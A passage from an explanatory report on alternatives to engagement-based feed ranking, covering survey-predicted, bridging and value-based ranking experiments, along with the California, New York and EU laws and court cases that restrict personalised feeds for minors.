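| Quality | A rating that is the same for every user | Paid raters, or a model trained on their ratings |
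| Bridging | Approval from people who usually disagree | Ratings or reactions, and an estimate of each person's side |
| Stated values | A language model's rating of the text, for example for compassion or hostility | The text, and a written list of values |

### Predicting answers to a survey

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, gives an unusually detailed account of survey-based ranking. A large social network asked viewers of recommended videos in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform to view similar posts. It showed the question at random, whether people had watched the video or skipped it, and received 63,708 answers.

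That is far too few to rank a feed. A typical user of the Chinese platform in the sleep-reminder experiment receives that many videos in about five months. Meta therefore trained a model to estimate how any user would answer about any video. Its inputs are mostly behavioural, such as the predicted chance of a like and how active the user has been. They also include facts about the video and any negative feedback.

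Suppose a woman often watches dieting videos to the end but wishes she saw fewer of them. She has never received the survey, and a new dieting video is a candidate for her feed. The inputs and weights below are invented.

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −1.0 |
| Predicted chance that she finishes it | 0.80 | 3 | +2.4 |
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.10 | 4 | +0.4 |
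| Predicted chance that she skips it | 0.10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.3 |

The model converts the total into the probability of a favourable answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)) = 0.79

Meta's system adds a bonus to the ranking score when this probability is above 0.76. When it is below 0.38, the system subtracts an amount that grows as the probability falls. The dieting video gets the bonus, because people who behave as she does usually said they would come back for more. The ranking is meant to reflect stated preferences, but hers are estimated only from what she watched.

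Answering the survey would hardly help her. Her reply would be one of tens of thousands in the training data, and the inputs that Bakhshi and colleagues list do not include a user's own earlier answers. Pressing "not interested" would help more. If that subtracted 2 from the total, the probability would drop to 0.33 and the video would lose points.

Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers overlapped very little with engagement signals. They present this as a strength because the survey adds new information. It is also the main technical difficulty, because the model has to predict the answers largely from those same signals. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation. Meta set its lower threshold so that 60 per cent of the unfavourable predictions would be right, excluding neutral answers. On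 that basis, users would have welcomed two in five of the videos it marked down.

Real survey answers were especially informative about new users with little history, raising the AUC for predicting whether they would return the next day from 0.63 to 0.70. But the ranking system uses estimated answers, and it has little behaviour to base those estimates on when a user is new.

In a 14-day test, adding the model to the ranking raised visits per user by 0.03 per cent. Presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent and reports of bad content by 1.36 per cent. The paper does not give the number of users. The drop in complaints suggests that even a weak model can find some of the videos people dislike.

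Bakhshi and colleagues also tested "Was this video worth your time?", but the answers did not improve predictions of who would return. A company that picks questions by how well the answers predict retention will therefore prefer the one about coming back, but someone who feels hooked could truthfully answer "very likely" to that question. The "worth your time" question may still be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 15-day Facebook test in 2020 in which adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent.

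### Topics and other requests

Platforms can ask users what they want instead of predicting it, but most users never tell them. One platform at the workshop found that measures such as making its controls easier to find could increase their use as much as tenfold, though from a base of a few per cent at most. The effect of a request may also not last. Meta's *Ranking and content* explains that pressing "Show more" or "Show less" changes the scores of similar posts only temporarily.

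Pinterest, a site for collecting images, lets people specify a body type, hair pattern or skin tone, and can then favour matching pictures, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. Thousands of pictures still match a request for curly hairstyles, so the system needs another signal, usually predicted engagement, to rank them.

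### Ratings of quality

Quality scores need no information about the user, so they work equally well for new users. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used professional raters and also compared the traffic a website gets from Facebook with its traffic from elsewhere, on the theory that a site almost nobody visits directly probably relies on clickbait.

Companies can have commercial reasons to rank feeds for something other than engagement. Pinterest warned that ranking purely for engagement can bring up low-quality or even harmful material, according to MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*. Pinterest also adjusts the whole feed for variety, which Social Media Today says the company considers key to driving engagement.

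Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that quality and engagement tend to conflict most on politics and health. These are also the subjects where people are most likely to dispute a company's idea of quality.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging ranks items by agreement between groups that usually disagree, rather than by the company's judgement. A simple version scores each item by the lower of two groups' ratings, as in this invented example on a scale of 1 to 5.

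| | Republicans | Democrats | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Post B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Post A has the higher average, but post B has the higher bridging score. X uses the same idea to choose which user-written fact-checking notes to display. In a 2020 internal Facebook study, comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be better and more respectful than those that appealed to one side.

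The Belfer Center's *How Platform Recommendation Systems Might Reduce Division and Strengthen Democracy* argues that bridging can make feeds less divisive without more censorship. But bridging has drawbacks. It can favour posts that nobody loves, such as post B, and an accurate report of one party's scandal could score badly because that party's supporters dislike it. To use real reactions, a platform also has to estimate which side each user is on, usually from past behaviour, and political opinions are among the traits people most want to keep private.

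### Moving hostile posts down X's feed

Language models can score posts for values that users never rate. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into ranking targets. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied the idea to real feeds on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The journal Science published the final version in November 2025.

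Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The software moved flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra flagged posts in the other. The changes ran for a week in the summer of 2024, after three days with normal feeds. Each experiment had its own comparison group.

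| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Flagged posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Each effect on warmth was barely statistically significant, but the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, called the work excellent but warned that it covered a short, heated period and only people who used X in a browser.

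Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome told the same outlet that the study helps reconcile earlier results, because changing which side people hear from does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. His explanation is plausible, but the chronological feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment showed people much less uncivil content and did not change their attitudes. That feed also showed more political posts, which may have offset any benefit from the reduced incivility.

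The early version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent or in the rates of likes and reposts. But according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version reported that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they reacted slightly more often to the posts they did see.

### Five methods on three platforms

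In a larger test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three of the five ranking methods through a competition and two themselves. A sixth group kept the platforms' own rankings.

| Method | What it did | Affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
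|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | Reordered posts by qualities such as compassion and curiosity | No significant change |
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations of liberals or conservatives | No significant change |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | No significant change |
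| Add news | Inserted news from 95 outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

The combined effect is very small. It includes a fall of 1.5 points, on a 100-point scale, in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one. Part of that fall came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. The methods had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The diverse-approval method is also a weak test of bridging, because it relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, which the researchers did not systematically check.

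People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms cannot assume their current rankings are the best for business. The result for X supports this, but the researchers do not know why X differed. The extension also did not work on phones, where most people use social media.

Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team had not tested the methods enough on users beforehand, or that news about the other side is "a downer". Some of the researchers are now building similar feeds for the social network Bluesky.

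William Brady and colleagues have tested such a feed on Bluesky, which lets outsiders supply the ranking. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The third feed gave less weight to toxic posts and people who post constantly, and more to constructive posts. It contained less outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. People's own posting and liking did not differ significantly between the feeds.

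This study is better evidence about engagement ranking itself than the comparisons on X, because the researchers controlled the ranking formula. However, enjoyment is not the same as time spent, and Bluesky's users lean left.

### Whether lost engagement comes back

Three weeks after YouTube began ranking trashy, tabloid-like videos lower, viewing had fallen by 0.5 per cent. After three months, people were watching more than a comparison group whose rankings had not changed, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In Facebook's long test of ranking without quality terms, an early gain became a loss.

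Nieman Lab reports that people who work at platforms describe the same pattern, in which engagement drops after a well-meant change and then slowly rebounds, but that companies usually cancel such tests too early to see the rebound. They have a financial incentive to do so. If Meta's advertising revenue fell in proportion to time spent, a 0.5 per cent drop in time spent would cost the company about $300 million a quarter at its 2026 revenue level.

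Two cases that the companies measured themselves are encouraging but thin evidence, since a change that permanently lost users would be less likely to become public. Both concern low-quality material such as clickbait, which people tend to regret. Kleinberg's model would predict a recovery in such cases, because removing videos that people watch only on impulse makes the platform more worth returning to. It would not necessarily predict one after the removal of hostile political posts, which some users want. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey-based ranking models was linked to long-term retention, but workshop participants knew of no clear public evidence for this. Meta's 14-day test is too short to provide it.

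### Gaming and the choice of values

Creators would adapt to any new target, as they did when Facebook's ranking gave points for comments. Stray and colleagues dropped a measure of nuance because they found it mainly rewarded long comments, so anyone could have raised their score by writing more. Users can also abuse controls, for example by reporting posts they want to bury, and some platforms limit how much these reports count. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because nobody can choose to receive one.

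Someone also has to decide what counts as good. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers on the X experiment, stressed in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team removed no posts because it was concerned about censorship. But participants saw 91 per cent fewer of the flagged posts, which is not very different from removal for the people who wrote them. One of the eight attitudes, opposition to bipartisanship, can be a respectable political position, although a post was flagged only if it also expressed at least three of the others.

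Brady says in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that the Bluesky feed only reduces the influence of extreme users, without making claims about what is good or bad. That is hard to reconcile with Northwestern's description, in which the feed also favoured constructive dialogue over toxic posts. Surveys can also hide value judgements. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention".

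Ranking by engagement also involves a choice of values, but the company can say that it follows what users do. It would have a better defence if it let users choose the values themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and others that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Some would use the tool to avoid their opponents altogether, since the simulated feed based on stated preferences in the X audit was calmer but more one-sided. Most would probably never change the settings, so they would still see the company's default ranking.

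## Laws that restrict engagement ranking in California and the European Union

A platform that stops ranking by engagement risks losing users to competitors that continue, which is one reason to require the change by law. California, New York and the European Union have begun to act, mostly to protect children, but their restrictions differ. California's main law covers feeds that use information about the user, while the EU's proposed rule for minors mainly covers feeds that learn from the user's behaviour.

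### What California calls an addictive feed

California enacted the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) in September 2024. It defines an addictive feed as one that selects or orders users' posts based wholly or partly on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A feed can meet this definition even if nobody is addicted to it and the company is not aiming for engagement.

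Under the law's exceptions, a service may show posts from accounts the user has asked to see, results for searches it does not store, private messages, and the next item in a series by the same creator. A chronological feed of followed accounts therefore remains lawful for users of any age.

The definition covers some feeds that are not ranked by engagement and excludes some that are. A feed ranked by predicted survey answers would count as addictive because the predictions come from each user's behaviour. A list of the most-replied-to posts in the country would not count if everyone saw the same list, even though it ranks purely by engagement and could reward provocative posts.

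Under California law, platforms may not give minors an addictive feed without verifiable parental consent. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the law also sets a default limit of one hour a day and turns personalisation off by default. Until the end of 2026, the ban applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, the company must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before showing the feed.

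### From the first lawsuit to the August ruling

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block the law in November 2024. Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, blocked its limits on notifications at night and during school hours, partly because other kinds of apps could still send them. He left the rules on feeds in place.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, mostly agreed with Davila in September 2025. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so a trade group could not settle the question for all its members at once. It found the challenge to the age checks premature because the state had not yet written the rules for them. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because it considered this a restriction on speech that the state could have avoided.

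Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases over their feeds. On 5 August 2026 Davila denied a preliminary injunction, ruling that the companies were unlikely to win under the First Amendment. The injunction would have stopped the state from enforcing the contested provisions while the case continued, so the ruling was not a final judgment on the law.

The dispute is now back at the Ninth Circuit. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta argued in an October filing there that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children".

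### The question left open by *Moody v. NetChoice*

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards. The majority also said it was not ruling on feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

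California needs a stronger justification to regulate a personalised feed if the feed counts as speech. If it does not, the state needs only a rational reason. Otherwise, the state must show at least that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Laws that single out speech for its content face a stricter test, which few pass.

Judge Davila treated personalised feeds as unprotected by the First Amendment, writing that such a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform that bans posts about self-harm has made a value judgement, whereas one that shows someone cat videos has only predicted that this person will watch them, which doesn't require anyone at the company to have an opinion about the content.

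California can also argue that the law applies regardless of what the posts say. It restricts a method of selecting posts, whether they are about football or politics. A teenager may still search for any video, follow any account or ask a parent for permission to use the personalised feed.

The companies can reply that editors have always tried to guess what readers want, and that a front page is still speech when the editor guesses well. Their ranking formulas also include quality scores and demotions for harmful posts, with weights set by people at the company, so their feeds do more than predict behaviour. If the Supreme Court's exception covers only feeds that respond "solely" to users' actions, it may apply to few large platforms.

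That argument describes current feeds well, but SB 976 does not forbid most of those judgements. A company could still demote clickbait or promote reliable news if it did so for everyone. It would have to stop using predictions about the individual minor, which are the part of the score least like an editorial opinion.

Minors also have a constitutional right to receive speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, and was not persuaded by studies that showed only correlations. California has a stronger argument now than it had in 2011, because SB 976 does not make any post unavailable. But teenagers cannot search for subjects they have never heard of, so on a platform with billions of posts, removing recommendations can keep them from a subject almost as effectively as removing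 the posts would.

The feeds reflect users' interests less accurately than Davila's comparison with a mirror suggests. X users rated political posts in their ranked feed lower than those in the chronological feed, so the ranked feed reflected what they reacted to better than what they wanted. Turning on the ranked feed also changed whom people followed. These findings don't help the companies much, though, because a feed that reflects a user's interests inaccurately is still not a message from the company.

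If courts accept that ranking is the companies' own speech, the companies could also lose some of their protection from lawsuits, because Section 230 does not cover a company's own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl was the company's own expression. Section 230 therefore did not block her mother's claims over her death.

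California seems to have the better argument about a feed like TikTok's, which depends heavily on predictions from watch time. Its case is weakened by the law's broad definition, which covers any feed that uses personal information even "in part", including one shaped mostly by a company's own standards. The Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling allows the court to uphold the law for some feeds and reject it for others.

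### A stricter Californian law and New York's rules

In early September 2026, California's legislature went further without waiting for the appeal and passed a bill that prohibits platforms outright from algorithmically recommending content to users under 16, according to MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass Ban On 'Addictive' Features* (2026). *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill became law that month in a package of 13 and also bans autoplay for that age group.

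The bill began as a complete ban on social media for young people. EPIC had pressed legislators to regulate design instead of young people's access, and praised them for making the change. In one respect, the new law is harder to justify under the First Amendment than SB 976, because its ban on personalised feeds has no exception for families who would have agreed to one.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, is closer to SB 976. It requires parental consent before a platform gives anyone under 18 an addictive feed or sends them notifications about it overnight. The state finished the detailed rules in July 2026, and companies must comply from 25 January 2027 (Kalau, 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*).

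Congress may leave these laws in place. A federal bill on children's online safety, also named the KIDS Act, would preserve state laws that give greater protection, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The existing right to a feed without profiling

Adults in the EU can already refuse a personalised feed on the largest services. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer each recommender system in at least one version that does not use profiling. The EU's privacy law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts is one way to comply.

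Article 38 lets platforms keep the personalised feed as the default. Other parts of the Act require them to make the choice of feed easily accessible where people see it, and ban interfaces that manipulate users or hinder a free choice.

The Amsterdam District Court enforced these rules against Meta in October 2025. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that Facebook and Instagram made the alternative feed hard to find and returned people to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The court ruled that users don't have a real choice if their selection keeps resetting. It ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and lasting setting, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

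The ruling came from urgent proceedings in a national court, so it did not settle the matter for the rest of the EU. It is still useful evidence that a company can formally comply with a right while making it tiresome to use, since someone who has to find the same menu every morning will probably stop looking for it.

### Article 10 of the proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission wants to reverse the default for minors. It published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. Most news coverage concerned the proposed minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account, but the draft has more than 40 articles and deals largely with design, as Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*.

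Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, sets out what Article 10 would require of recommender systems used by minors:

- They must give "priority and primary weight" to preferences the user has explicitly stated.
- Recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour must be off by default.
- They must not use personal data collected outside the service.
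- They must not expose minors to suggested content that puts their privacy, safety or security at risk, including when the risk comes from seeing similar material repeatedly.

Companies would also have to measure quality, safety and mental health when they evaluate these systems, and would not be allowed to design them to exploit a minor's attention. These requirements go much further than a ban on relying solely on engagement, which a platform could satisfy by adding one survey question to a formula otherwise based on clicks and watch time.

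Recital 28, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law, defines the implicit signals. The distinction between implicit and explicit signals comes from guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission issued in 2025. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes those guidelines as the first regulatory framework to make this distinction. Unlike the guidelines, Article 10 would be binding.

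A hypothetical example shows why the draft contains both of the first two duties. A 16-year-old has chosen football as a topic. The platform gives a weight of 3 to whether a video matches that choice and a weight of 1 to the share of the video the user is predicted to watch.

| Video | Matches chosen topic | Predicted share watched | Score | Score without implicit signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight between football fans | 1 | 0.90 | 3.90 | 3 |
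| Football tactics | 1 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 3 |
| Extreme dieting | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The explicit preference has the larger weight, so it keeps the dieting video at the bottom. But among thousands of football videos that match equally well, predicted watch time would decide the order, and the fight video would come first. Switching off the implicit signal removes that advantage, and the platform then has to order the videos another way, such as by date, quality or chance.

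Much also depends on whether the law treats a "like" as an explicit preference, since researchers classify likes differently. If it does, a platform could build most of a teenager's feed from likes and would have a reason to prompt for them constantly. If it does not, many users will have given the system almost no explicit preferences to use.

The proposal and SB 976 would treat several familiar feeds differently.

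| Feed for a 16-year-old | SB 976, without a parent's consent | KIDS Act proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Videos on topics the user has chosen | Doubtful | Favoured |
| Videos like those the user watched to the end | Not allowed | Off by default |

The EU's approach is more precise than California's because it preserves personalisation that a teenager has asked for. It is also weaker in one respect, because it sets a default that somebody may change. Rijo's headline summary, that recommender systems "must drop" these signals for minors, overstates the duty.

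*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that, in addition to the protections in Article 10, Article 9 would prohibit social media and video platforms from encouraging compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and rewards that users lose if they stay away.

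The rules on accounts depend on age:

| Age | Account | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | None, with limited access to children's video services through a guardian's account | Off |
| 13 and 14 | Limited account set up by a guardian, at most one hour a day | Minors' rules |
| 15 to 17 | Own account | Minors' rules |
| 18 and over | Own account | Minors' rules unless the service has established that the user is an adult |

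The last row could make the law important for adults too, because anyone who declines to prove their age would get a teenager's feed. That might suit many people who have never used a ranking control.

The age limit applies only to services that pose a risk to younger users, and a profiling-based recommender is enough to make a service risky. In principle, a company could keep younger teenagers by redesigning its feed and removing public livestreams, contact with strangers, recommendations from outside the user's existing connections and features that encourage endless use. Dreyer observes that every large platform currently meets at least one of these risk criteria. Few are likely to make all the necessary changes to keep 13-year-olds.

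### An off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed milder rules for adults on 11 November 2026, in the Digital Fairness Act. The Act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to social media, shops, streaming services, booking sites and games. Article 17 would let users turn off addictive features. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) gives endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage further purchases as examples.

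The features would stay on until the user turned them off. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, described the aim as "more choice and control for consumers", and an off switch fits that aim better than a ban. It also changes nothing for adults who are happy with these features.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still gives users too much of the responsibility. Meta's figures on hidden like counts considerably strengthen her objection, because they showed how few people change a default.

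The off switch could also do less than it appears to if it mainly affects endless scrolling, because a feed that stops after 30 posts can still choose those posts by predicted engagement. Article 38 already lets users choose a different ranking, but only on the largest platforms.

The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. The estimate covers all the proposed measures together, so it is little guide to the effect of the off switch alone.

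Enforcement would be much stronger than under the old directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A general ban on deceptive interfaces would apply to every business with a website or app, and should make it harder for companies to hide the switch or keep asking users to reverse it.

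The two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). The Digital Services Act refers to the idea only in a recital, on interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions" (DSA Observatory, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, 2026). The Commission has relied on the Act's general duties in its cases against TikTok and Meta.

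As of December 2026, both proposals still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so neither is law. The Commission has been collecting public comments on the KIDS Act. If legislators adopt the Digital Fairness Act as drafted, companies will have 12 months to comply after it enters into force.

In 2025, a European Parliament committee called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to Lewis Silkin's *European parliamentary committee pushes for tougher rules* (2025). In July 2026, an expert panel recommended binding rules to remove or disable recommenders tuned for maximum engagement by default, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children*.

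### Reasons to restrict

Weak self-control is a good reason to give people better tools, but a less convincing reason to decide for them. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, a tool that let people set their own time limits reduced their use. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people could not raise it when tempted. A switch that turns off a feature would protect people much less if they could reverse it immediately, so legislators could require a delay before the feature comes back.

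Every feed needs a default, and few people change defaults, so a platform that chooses the default largely decides what most users see. That strengthens the case for setting the default by law, even for adults. But it doesn't show which default people would prefer if they thought about it, and few people say in surveys that they would switch personalised recommendations off.

Harm to others is a reason to restrict feeds even when every user is content. If politicians write harsher posts because the ranking rewards them, a person who uses a chronological feed is still affected. But the laws in California and New York, and Article 10, protect minors, while politicians write mainly for adults who can vote. A rule meant to change what parties and publishers produce would have to cover most of the audience, and none of these laws does so directly. The evidence that feeds have made society more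 hostile is also too weak to support a rule that broad.

The argument is stronger when applied to pressure among schoolchildren. American students would have paid for everyone at their college to leave TikTok, though a new ranking rule would leave them all on it. Still, if engagement ranking keeps a whole class online at night, a rule that applies to all of them can change that when no single pupil could. Allowing parental consent undermines this, because once most parents agree, the remaining children are under the same pressure as before. California's ban for under-16s avoids that problem but overrules parents.

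Children are also the clearest exception to the idea that people can look after their own interests. Verfassungsblog's *Specifying a Fourth Integrity* (2026) argues that a child cannot meaningfully consent to a design that shapes the abilities she would later use to consent. Clearer notices or easier complaints would not solve that problem. The argument is persuasive for a nine-year-old but much less so for a 17-year-old, yet SB 976 and Article 10 treat everyone under 18 alike in most respects. Whether feeds reshape a child's judgement is also an empirical question, and studies of adolescents have so far measured mood and hours of use rather than judgement.

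*Commission survey shows children want better rules to ensure digital fairness* (European Commission, 2026) reports that 48 per cent of almost 5,000 children called for rules on design that keeps users online for longer. They answered through a platform for children who take part in EU consultations, so they may be more interested in regulation than other children.

### Reasons not to restrict

Restricting personalised ranking also takes away some of its benefits. Personalised rankings helped shoppers find furniture they kept and helped Netflix users watch more titles they liked. A teenager might similarly benefit from a feed that finds other people with the same rare illness or unusual hobby. FPF's *Youth Personalization Report* (2026) also includes protective functions among the benefits of personalisation. To stop showing someone diet videos after the tenth one, a platform has to keep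 a record of what it has already shown them.

Article 10 deals with this better than SB 976 because a teenager can name the hobby and receive more of it. The loss falls mainly on people who don't know what to ask for and on unknown creators nobody thinks to request. A simpler feed also doesn't guarantee better material. In 2020, Facebook's chronological feed had less uncivil content than the ranked one but far more posts from untrustworthy sources.

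Opponents also say that legislators have not shown the harm. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". Its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and says the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that such design causes addiction. He adds that a test of "excessive" use could also apply to books and television.

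Grady is right about the diagnosis, and the word "addictive" suggests more certainty than the research provides. But a law can reasonably deal with something less serious than a disorder. The people who voluntarily limited their phone use wanted to use their phones less, though most of them were not ill. Grady's point about books is harder to answer. Without a measure of excessive use, regulators may treat any successful design as suspect, and companies will not know in advance what they must change.

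The laws could improve the evidence about harm. New York's rules take effect on a known date, while many other states have no such rules, so researchers could compare teenagers across states as they compared colleges that gained Facebook at different times. The comparison would be weaker if companies changed their feeds nationwide or if Meta's settlement with most of the states changed teenagers' use everywhere at once. Uncertainty about the harm is a reason to collect such data and revise the rules. It is also a better argument against a permanent ban than against a default that legislators can change.

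Age checks are a more serious drawback because they affect everyone. A platform cannot treat minors differently without working out which users are minors. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the proposal would put online services behind age gates and undermine all users' privacy. The proposal would give platforms six months to check existing accounts and require them to disable any whose holder's age they could not establish.

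Some age checks are less intrusive than others. Dreyer reports that a platform could skip verification when it is highly confident that a user is old enough, such as when the account is many years old or has a credit card attached. A system that confirms only that someone is over 15 also reveals less about them than a copy of their passport would. But to estimate age from behaviour, a platform would have to profile users before it knew whether the law allowed it to. A rule that applied to every user's default feed would need no age checks, though it would restrict far more adults.

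Evasion will reduce the benefits, though nobody yet knows by how much. Teenagers can borrow an adult's account or pretend to live somewhere else. The KIDS Act's age limit applies to accounts, so under-15s could still watch videos on sites like YouTube without signing in. The limit also doesn't cover messaging services. Most adults who left Facebook or Instagram spent the time they saved on other apps, and teenagers may do the same.

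If the law favours explicit preferences, a platform could adapt by interrupting the feed with a large "more like this" button and counting each tap as a considered request. The ranking would then still depend on quick reactions. Article 10's wider duty not to exploit a minor's attention is meant to cover such designs, but a regulator would have to test how the button affects teenagers' feeds as well as check that it exists.
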